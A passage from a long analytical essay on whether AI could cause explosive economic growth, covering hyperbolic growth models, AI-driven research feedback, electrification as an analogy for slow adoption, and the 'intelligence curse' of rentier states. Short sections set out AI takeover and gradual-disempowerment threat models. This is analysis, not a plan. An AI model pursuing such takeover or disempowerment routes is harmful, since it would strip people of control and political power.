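*y*(*t*) = (*y*₀^(−*B*) − *sBt*)^(−1/*B*),

where *y*₀ is output at the start. The bracket shrinks to zero when *t* = 1/(*B* × *g*₀), where *g*₀ is the starting growth rate, and at that moment output is infinite. This can't literally happen, so the sensible reading is that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it.

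Roodman's main contribution was to add randomness. In his model, a shock in one decade changes the output from which the next decade grows, so plagues and lucky inventions have lasting effects. The model gives a range of probabilities for each date instead of a single curve. In the technical paper behind his post, he finds that an explosion is essentially inevitable, with a median date of 2047. His revised version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), has the same median. He offers it as an outside view, based only on the historical pattern, to compare with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

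Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the predicted ranges were the right width, only a fifth would. The ranges may be so wide that the data were unlikely to fall outside them, although some clustering is natural when a model is checked on the data used to fit it. The model poorly predicts the two most recent developments, the surge of the nineteenth century and the steady growth of the past few decades.

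The second failure affects the predicted date of infinite output. On a smooth curve with *B* = 0.55, if output doubled between 2000 and 2019, it would become infinite in about 2060. For that to happen in 2047, Roodman's median, the last doubling would have had to take about 13 years instead of 19. This calculation ignores the random shocks, but it suggests that his median is early partly because his model predicted faster recent growth than actually occurred.

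Earlier forecasts from hyperbolic curves are not encouraging. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is a few weeks away, and the population is a little over eight billion. According to Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, ten years after the forecast. Hanson's best hyperbola for world product reached infinity in 2004.

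### Doubts about the ancient data

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020) argues that the evidence for hyperbolic growth is much weaker than the smooth curves suggest. Ancient population figures are mostly informed guesses, and ancient growth was so slow that even small errors in them can greatly change the measured growth rate. Hanson's farming mode, for example, grew by about 0.076% a year. If the population estimate at one end of a thousand-year interval is wrong by a factor of two, the measured annual growth rate is wrong by about 0.07 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the farming mode's growth rate.

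Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's main statistical results show only that population growth has increased over time, which everyone already knew. A single jump around the Industrial Revolution could produce the same results without any steady acceleration before it. He would be surprised if one variable and a few stable parameters could describe ten thousand years of economic history. Of the alternatives to continuous acceleration, he finds it most likely that growth within each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

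Roodman replied in the discussion below the post that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, while a singularity requires only that *B* be above zero. He also objected that one can't say which model fits better without specifying how its errors behave, because any curve fits any data if the errors can be whatever is left over. Kremer had at least checked that his errors looked random. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he was impressed by Garfinkel's radiocarbon evidence of distinct accelerations in different regions when farming began. But he pointed out that Hanson's episodes also lead to explosive growth.

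The sign of *B* matters more than its value, as Roodman says, but unreliable data weaken the evidence for the sign too. If nobody knows how growth changed between 5000 BC and 1500, the case for acceleration is largely a comparison of the centuries before industrialisation with those after it, and one comparison can't distinguish a continuous process from a single event. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* is similarly cautious, concluding that it is unclear how much weight to put on the very long trend and how much on the recent period of stagnant growth.

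### Workers that investment can buy

People who expect explosive growth can accept much of this criticism, because their best argument comes from Kremer's mechanism. It operated when more output led to more people, and it broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. An economy can't directly invest in more people, but it can invest in more machines, so if AI systems can do the work of researchers and other workers, more output can again lead to more workers and the mechanism can resume.

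Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) uses this mechanism to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, enough to double it in about 2.6 years. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 30%, assuming that people develop sufficiently advanced AI.

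Erdil and Besiroglu work out when the loop would be strong enough. In their simplest model, output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is the stock of everything that investment can increase, and *β* measures how much output depends on *K*. They take from a well-known study of American productivity the estimate that 1% more research investment eventually raises *A* by about 0.32%, since ideas get harder to find. If research investment and *K* both grow by 1%, output grows by 0.32% + *β*%. When this exceeds 1%, output grows faster than the investment that produced it, and reinvesting it makes growth accelerate. The threshold is *β* = 0.68.

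At present *K* includes machines and buildings but not people. A typical value of *β* is about 0.3 and the sum is 0.62, so growth does not reinforce itself. If AI could replace human labour completely, *β* might be close to 1 and the sum about 1.32, which would be far enough above the threshold to leave some room for error in the estimates.

Their second argument is that copies of an AI system could expand the workforce so fast that output grows by 30% a year, even with existing technology. They assume that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that AI software could be as efficient. At 2023 hardware prices, a digital worker would cost about $15,000, and 30% growth would require the economy to save a fifth of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is near the top of the estimates they cite, the cost rises to $150,000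 and the economy would have to save all of its output. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would take about eight years to fall tenfold. The calculation leaves out robots and the effect of a huge demand for chips on chip prices.

This argument is better than extrapolating from past revolutions because it largely holds without the analogy. Erdil and Besiroglu write that they would still find the basic picture persuasive even if it turned out to be a poor account of economic history. The history then serves mainly to show that the world's growth rate can rise tenfold, since it has done so before.

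But the mechanism also depends on AI being able to substitute for people in nearly all work, which nobody has yet observed. We can learn little about this from the past, because neither ploughs nor steam engines could do research.

### What might block explosive growth

A machine that does most tasks can still leave the economy waiting for the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by supposing that AI makes all but a fraction *f* of tasks almost free, and that people move to the remaining ones. Output then rises by a factor of

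*f*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*),

where *ρ* is a negative number that measures how hard it is for one task to make up for another. If people still do a tenth of tasks and *ρ* is −1, output rises 100-fold. If they do a quarter of tasks and *ρ* is −2, it rises 8-fold.

Even the smaller increase would be enormous, but whether it counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Growth of 30% a year would raise output 8-fold in eight years. If the same increase took thirty years, growth would average about 7% a year, which is fast, but countries such as China have achieved it.

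Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth. These are six of the more important ones:

| Objection | Their answer | Would it block explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to hold for decades in many countries, against huge incentives to break them | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | The available land and energy would allow output to grow about 100-fold | Unlikely |
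| Some tasks take much longer to automate | The last tasks are the bottlenecks, so automating them produces a late burst of growth | Unlikely |
| People can't trust AI systems enough to deploy them widely | This works only if people have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| New ideas are harder to find than expected | Copying digital workers could still expand output | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Statistical agencies would probably adapt | Unlikely |

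On the first objection, they cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which ran from the 1780s to the 1840s. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, skilled workers left anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This shows that it is hard to stop a profitable technology from spreading. The example is less relevant to a government that wants to restrict AI at home, or to restrictions on the supply of advanced chips, which very few companies can make.

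Explosive growth may still be unlikely even if each objection to it is rated "unlikely" to be right. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their objections are not independent, because several depend on the same parameter *ρ*. This dependence lowers the chance that at least one objection is right, but it also means that a single wrong assumption could undermine the answers to several objections at once. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and advise against high confidence in that estimate.

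### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, asked what economic statistics should look like if rapid improvements in computing were about to cause a sharp rise in growth. In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computers and software can replace labour. If it is above 1, computing accounts for a growing share of production as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates even though innovation continues at a constant pace. If it is below 1, labour limits growth. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, describes a simulation in which the elasticity is 1.25 and technology improves capital by 10% a year.

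That assumption is quite favourable to a singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. But those estimates cover machines of all kinds, and AI might be a much closer substitute for a worker than a lathe is.

From the model Nordhaus derived six predictions. *Are we approaching the singularity*, a forum post, lists them with his results, which come out roughly as follows:

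| As a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth should speed up | It was slowing |
| The share of income going to owners of capital should rise towards 100% | It was rising, but slowly |
| Capital goods should become very cheap | Outside computing, their prices were falling only slowly |
| The stock of capital should grow relative to output | It was falling slightly |
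| Computers and software should become a larger part of the capital stock | They were, but would take more than a century to dominate it |
| Wages should grow faster | Wage growth was slowing |

Hanson counted four of the six predictions as failures. The two that succeeded concern capital's share of income and computing's share of the capital stock, and both shares were changing slowly. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near and probably would not come before 2100.

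This is a good model for a testable claim about a large historical change, because government statisticians already measure each quantity and anyone can rerun the tests with new data. It lacks only a year by which each quantity should have changed direction.

The tests give little warning, though. A fully automated sector that makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles in size every year would add only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little to notice in the national accounts. Seven years later, if nothing slowed it down, it would make up more than a tenth of the economy and add over ten percentage points a year to growth. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence that no such acceleration was already under way, but weak evidence about the second half of the century. His data also predate companies' use of AI agents for research.

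### Feedback in AI research in 2026

By 2026 many firms were using such systems, but productivity figures showed little sign of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its measured capabilities. They cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. These findings do not resemble the start of growth at 30% a year, although executives may be poor forecasters and slow adoption could be hiding larger gains, as it did with electricity.

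Any acceleration would probably show up earlier inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, mostly academic economists, ask whether AI research could speed itself up without more staff or computing power. A more capable system helps researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce a more capable system. This has the same form as Roodman's equation. Progress accelerates if making algorithms 1% better speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%. Otherwise, it slows down unless people keep adding resources.

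They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple every year, so the ratio is 1. The third is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

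To estimate the real figure, they compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies had not conclusively found that the earlier model made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have compounded to about ninefold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

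The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, since it is self-reported. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because experiments need computing power as well. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9%. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. For example, if productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the gain over those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

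The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite Anson Ho's 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. If Ho is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calibration as very rough, and it is most useful as a list of what to measure. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

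A self-sustaining acceleration might also be brief. If AI improves only some of the algorithms used to build a system, the others eventually limit progress. A program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Computing power could also run short. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local opposition.

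Progress may also stay narrow. AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, so research on algorithms could accelerate without much effect on medicine, construction or government. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

That distinction matters for forecasts of "a century in a decade". William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They base this mainly on how quickly AI research effort could grow, not on the spacing of past revolutions, so having only two ratios doesn't affect their argument. Their forecast does require broad progress, since a century of advances in software alone would not be a century of technological progress.

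Measured by output, the claim is less extreme than Hanson's. An economy growing at 2% a year grows about sevenfold in a century. Fitting that growth into ten years would take 22% a year, and fitting in a century of 3% growth would take 34%. To turn the claim into a dated forecast, one would have to specify the decade and whether a surge in patents or mathematical proofs would count if output kept growing at 3%.

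## Electrification and the slow spread of new technology

Forecasts of a century of progress in ten years assume that an economy can put inventions to use almost as fast as researchers produce them. People who doubt this usually point to the electric motor, which had clear advantages over the steam engine, but American factories took nearly forty years to benefit much from it.

The economic historian Paul David made electrification a famous case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which tried to explain why American productivity growth had slowed even as computers spread through offices. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that productivity growth had also been slow while electric power was spreading.

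### From steam shafts to single motors

David drew on Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which traced the change through the engineering journals of the period. In the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if most of the machines were idle, and turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

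Manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor turned 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam some distance away, but it changed nothing on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. A department could shut down without stopping the others. Group drive typically reduced coal use by 20 to 25%, but power generation accounted for at most about 3% of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

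The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. But it let owners arrange the machines in the order of production. Roofs no longer had to support shafts, so buildings could be lighter, and cranes could carry materials overhead. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

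Some engineers therefore knew by 1901 that the large gains came from rearranging the factory rather than from saving coal. But group drive remained common through the First World War, and a Maine shoe factory was still turning its old shafts with electric motors in 1962.

### Why productivity rose so late

The table combines figures from Devine, from David, and from David's later work with Gavin Wright. The growth rates come from the index of manufacturing output per hour that Devine reproduces.

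| Year | Electric share of the power driving factory machinery | Growth in output per hour over the following decade (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 1.4 |
| 1899 | Just under 5% | 1.3 |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.1 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 5.6 |
| 1929 | 78% | 2.0 (to 1937) |

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the slow start mainly to old factories that still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam-powered building had little reason to replace it. Electricity was also expensive until regional utilities began cutting their prices around 1914. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design for unit drive from the start.

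The labour market was also changing. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than they had been a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and these labour market changes together. They find that industries that electrified more made better use of their capital, which suggests that electricity contributed, but nobody can say how much of the 5.6% it explains.

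The length of the lag is also uncertain. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, separated the long-run trend from booms and slumps. They date the American acceleration to 1906–1924 and treat part of the growth of the 1920s as cyclical. If they are right, productivity began to pick up when less than a quarter of factory power was electric, about 25 years after Edison's first power stations. They also find an acceleration alongside electrification in Britain and Japan but none in Germany, where they think the war was too disruptive.

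In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David defends this history as a reason not to be disappointed too early. He denies that it shows that a productivity surge must eventually come or how fast computers will spread, and he warns that close numerical matches between the two cases are probably coincidences. In the terms used earlier, he uses the history as a heuristic and does not make a dated forecast.

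### The four stages of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than David, because they hold that the mechanism which slowed electricity will also slow AI. They separate the invention of a method from the making of products, the first uses of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own kind of evidence. Here are his stages beside the corresponding steps in the factories:

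| Stage | Electric power | AI | Where progress shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The dynamo and the motor | Large language models | Benchmark scores |
| Products | Motors reliable enough to sell to factories | A code editor with AI built in | Experiments on how much a product improves people's work |
| Early adoption | Motors turning the old shafts | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use |
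| Adaptation | Unit drive in redesigned factories | Firms, industries and laws that have changed to suit AI | Economic statistics |

Invention can move very quickly while the later stages take decades. Even when a system scores higher on a benchmark, a hospital still has to retrain its staff, and liability for mistakes still has to be settled. Narayanan also thinks slow adoption holds back the product stage, because developers have already used most of what a system can learn from the internet. The next improvements have to come from experience in real work, which a system gets only where people let it operate. Self-driving cars were stuck in this loop for decades, since they needed time on the road to become safe and had to be fairly safe to be allowed on the road.

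Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that people will probably stay in charge. A capable system gains power only when someone gives it permissions, and organisations normally extend these after it has done well at less important tasks. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They favour resilience, meaning many ordinary defences spread across society. For example, they would rather stop a fraudulent email at the recipient's spam filter than rely on a model to refuse to write it, since the model can't distinguish a fraudulent request from an honest one. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few actors, partly because that would concentrate power.

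The companion essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says the core of the thesis is this causal framework, not any particular effect of AI. That is reasonable for a theory, but it makes the thesis harder to refute, because almost any single contrary result could be treated as one of those particular effects.

### Four predictions and the results so far

If the mechanism does carry over to AI, we should see four things:

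1. Firms' use of AI should rise by a few percentage points a year. A rise of twenty points in a year would count against it.
2. Individuals should try AI long before they do much of their work with it. It would count against the mechanism if AI already featured in a large share of working hours.
3. Profits should lag behind use. If the share of firms that profit from AI grew as fast as the share that use it, the prediction would fail.
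4. Where AI speeds up one step of a job, the finished output should rise much less than the output of that step.

These are weaker tests than real forecasts, because the results were available before anyone wrote the predictions down in this form.

The best figures on firms come from the US Census Bureau, which regularly surveys businesses of all sizes. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and about a tenth said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to nearly a fifth, mostly because of the new wording. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that use, as measured by the new question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

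At that rate of six points a year, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. Electric power never gained more than about three points a year in the factories. So firms are adopting AI slowly by the standards of people who expect an imminent transformation, but about twice as fast as factories electrified. This comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm counts as a user if one employee drafts letters with it, whereas the electrical figures measure how much of the machinery ran on electricity.

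Individual take-up was much faster. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming found that nearly 40% of working-age American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, a faster uptake than that of personal computers or the internet. The electrical analogy fits this poorly, because factory owners could not try out a redesigned factory for free, as people can with generative AI. But in his slides, Narayanan compares the 40% with an estimate that AI was assisting with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, which is what the second prediction requires. That estimate is for 2024, and the share has probably grown since.

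His figures also give an idea of how large an effect to expect. He puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of the effort on the work it assists with. Suppose that a share *s* of production uses a new method that cuts costs by a fraction *δ*. The average cost is then 1 − *δs*, and productivity grows at the rate

*δ* × (d*s*/d*t*) / (1 − *δs*).

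If *s* follows the usual S-shaped curve, on which d*s*/d*t* is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), this rate peaks when *s* = (1 − √(1 − *δ*)) / *δ*. With *δ* = 0.25 the peak comes at 54%, which explains David's remark that the largest effect arrives only after the halfway mark. When *s* is 3.5%, productivity is growing at about 12% of its peak rate. We should therefore expect a small effect in the national figures at this stage, whether or not a large one is coming.

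McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. We would expect this pattern if many firms are still adding AI to old ways of working, as factories once attached electric motors to their old shafts. But a rise of 13 points in a year is fast, and suggests that large companies may adopt AI well ahead of the small ones that dominate the Census figures. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and its respondents decide for themselves what counts as scaling.

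The clearest support comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Programmers still have to review and test the code, someone has to decide what is worth building, and users have only so much time for new programs. AI is better suited to coding than to any other work, so similarly large gaps are likely elsewhere. Still, the 30% increase in releases is about what Crocker reported for electric drive in 1901, and programmers reached it within a few years of the first AI coding tools.

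The profit and software results fit slow diffusion well, the Census figures fit it partly, and the speed of individual take-up fits it poorly.

Weak productivity figures fit the analogy with electrification, but we would also see them if AI were less useful than its makers claim. David faced the same difficulty with computers and listed overselling as one of three possible explanations, along with poor statistics and a slow transition. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* points out that a new technology can seem to reduce productivity at first, because firms spend time and money on learning before it produces anything. Employment can mislead too. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* describes how railways at first increased the number of horses in America, because goods still had to travel between the station and the farm.

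To distinguish a slow transition from an overrated technology, researchers would have to compare firms that have redesigned their work around AI with similar firms that have only bought it. Firms that only bought AI should gain little under either explanation, but firms that redesigned their work should gain a lot only if the benefits of AI, like those of electricity, depend on such redesign.

### Electricity did no research

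The most serious objection to the analogy is that a motor could not design a better motor, teach workers to use it or rearrange the factory, whereas AI systems can already do some of each. If they improve enough, they could speed up all four of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, including the ones that people now carry out at human speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor infer, because the effects might be gradual only at first.

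The AI companies' own figures support the objection, if they are accurate. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. According to a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

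These numbers warrant caution. Both companies are measuring themselves, and both gain with investors if their systems look powerful. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and people still supervise the work it "leads". Lines of code are a poor measure of research, as the software study shows. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

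Outside researchers have also found AI agents weaker at research than at engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and newer models have come out since.

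Even if the companies' figures are accurate, they may be a poor guide to other firms. General Electric's own plant in Schenectady was probably the first large factory to use group drive, and by early 1892 it had 43 motors in perhaps 40 departments. The company made the equipment, employed people who understood it and wanted to show it to customers. Seven years later, electricity still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. Anthropic and OpenAI are in General Electric's position, with the further advantage that their staff can change a procedure without asking a regulator.

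Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the objection follows from their four stages. Faster research mostly speeds up invention, which was not the slow stage. Even if AI generates many more ideas, a new drug still needs trials on patients, and a bank still has to satisfy its regulators. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, discussed above, the feedback within AI research may also not yet be strong enough to sustain itself.

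This answer works well for hospitals and banks, but less well for work done entirely on computers. Expensive power, one of the three things that delayed electrification, has mostly no equivalent for AI, because firms already have computers and internet connections. Old equipment is also less of an obstacle when an AI system can use the same programs and forms as an employee. But firms still have to discover a better way of organising the work, which took the factories decades. AI systems might help with that, but nobody has yet measured how much. Researchers could track how long firms take to go from buying an AI product to redesigning a process around it, and whether each year's adopters do this faster than the last. If the time falls sharply, electricity is a poor guide to the rest of the transition.

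### Harm from a few systems

Adoption figures are averages over an economy, and some dangers do not depend on the average. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in August 1945, about nine years before a nuclear power station first supplied a public grid. An estimate of the danger of nuclear technology based on its share of the electricity supply would have been zero in 1945.

An AI takeover might need wide adoption if it worked by making people dependent on AI systems they could no longer remove. Slow diffusion would then give people time to notice and respond. But a cyberattack or an engineered disease might need only one capable system and a few computers. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a single company's tests, so it did not depend on how many other firms had reorganised their work around AI.

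Slow diffusion is also a problem for the policy of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor base on it. Resilience depends on hospitals, utilities and local governments installing better defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect these organisations to change slowly. Criminals have no procurement rules to follow and no investment in old equipment to protect, so they may well adopt new tools before their targets do.

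## States that live on oil revenue

AI may eventually do much of the work that people now do for pay. Writers who compare AI with oil ask how this would affect ordinary people's political power. Governments that live on oil revenue need little money from their citizens, and many give them little say. If governments and companies came to live on income from AI, they might neglect people for the same reason.

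*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes this argument at length, using two ideas from political science. The first is the rentier state, which gets much of its revenue from rents (payments for something it controls, such as an oil field) rather than from taxing what its citizens produce. The second is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty or worse government than expected.

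### From revenue to rights

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, by voting or by revolting. A state that taxes wages gains from good schools and reliable courts, because productive citizens pay more tax. A state that sells oil needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil to a port. They expect AI to weaken the position of ordinary people in four steps:

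1. AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, so wages shrink and governments raise their money from companies that build or use AI.
2. People lose bargaining power, because employers no longer compete for them and the state no longer needs their taxes.
3. Schools, benefits and other public services stop paying for themselves, so governments cut them.
4. People who have neither money nor anything the powerful need find it hard to defend their political rights.

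The first step is the most speculative. Drago and Laine expect large firms to stop hiring junior staff, then to dismiss existing staff from the bottom up. They cite a guess by Matthew Barnett, the critic of the conquest and gorilla analogies, that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and two in three before 2125. The argument doesn't require wages to fall that far, only to stop being an important source of revenue.

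Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one that comes with oil. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out, but AI does not run out. AI might also replace the soldiers and officials that even an oil state has to keep loyal. A government that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind a rival that let its companies reinvest the money. Drago and Laine do not consider any of this inevitable, and propose spreading control of AI widely and building systems that help people work instead of replacing them.

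*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends similar reasoning beyond revenue. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. As AI takes over people's roles, each of these systems is under less pressure to respond to what people want, and the systems can reinforce one another. For example, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws can make it easier to do without workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI system that tries to seize power.

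The two accounts differ in who ends up in charge. In *The Intelligence Curse*, power probably goes to humans, at least for a while, specifically the owners of AI companies and the governments that tax them. That would be terrible for most people, but it is not an AI takeover as defined earlier. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the owners and officials may lose control too, because whoever relies on human judgment loses to competitors who don't.

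*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they combine uninterrupted technological progress with a slow loss of human power. This is a weakness because a slow process gives people many chances to interrupt it. Mass unemployment would anger them while they could still vote, strike and block the building of data centres. Whether they would succeed is a political question, which the evidence from oil states should help answer.

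### What oil does to democracy

Most of the early evidence came from case studies of the Middle East. Nearly every government there was authoritarian, so researchers could not use these cases to separate the effect of oil from the effects of religion, culture or colonial history.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's exports of oil, gas and coal, as a share of GDP, predicted its democracy score five years later. Scores ran from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The test allowed for the country's earlier score, its income, its Muslim population, the year, and whether it was one of the rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

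Each extra ten percentage points of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.35 points lower. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect but crops did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private owners. When Ross controlled for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula, the oil effect shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant.

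He also tested several mechanisms by adding a measure of each to the model and checking how much of the oil effect it absorbed:

| Proposed mechanism | What he measured | Fall in the oil effect |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who pay little tax demand less say | Share of revenue from taxes on goods, services, incomes and profits | 17% |
| Governments use oil money to buy support | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% |
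| Governments use oil money for repression | Military spending as a share of national income | 6% |

These reductions are small, so most of the effect remains unexplained, though the measures are crude. The tax result also faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one. He calls his tests of the mechanisms suggestive, not conclusive.

Ross's tax measure includes taxes on company profits. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would therefore count as one that taxes its economy, which in his data goes with more democracy. His result can't show whether taxing wages has a political effect that taxing profits lacks, and Drago and Laine's argument depends on that difference.

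Second, Ross's rentier governments discourage dissent with low taxes and generous services, whereas Drago and Laine expect cuts to services. Ross's work supports the link from oil to weaker political rights much better than the link from oil to worse public services.

Ross also found that oil does more harm in poor countries. In his model, a new field that exports $10 billion of oil a year costs a country of 20 million people 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. This is mostly because the same field is a smaller part of a richer economy. AI might become a large part of even a rich one. Suppose it doubled a country's income, so that half of GDP came from AI, and that this half acted like oil exports. With Ross's coefficients, the change in the score would be

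−0.0346 × 50 + 0.922 × ln 2 = −1.73 + 0.64 ≈ −1.1 points.

The first term is the harm from dependence and the second is the benefit of higher income. The result suggests that already being rich would not be enough protection, but it is not a forecast, because no country in his data resembled this one.

### The dispute over Ross's result

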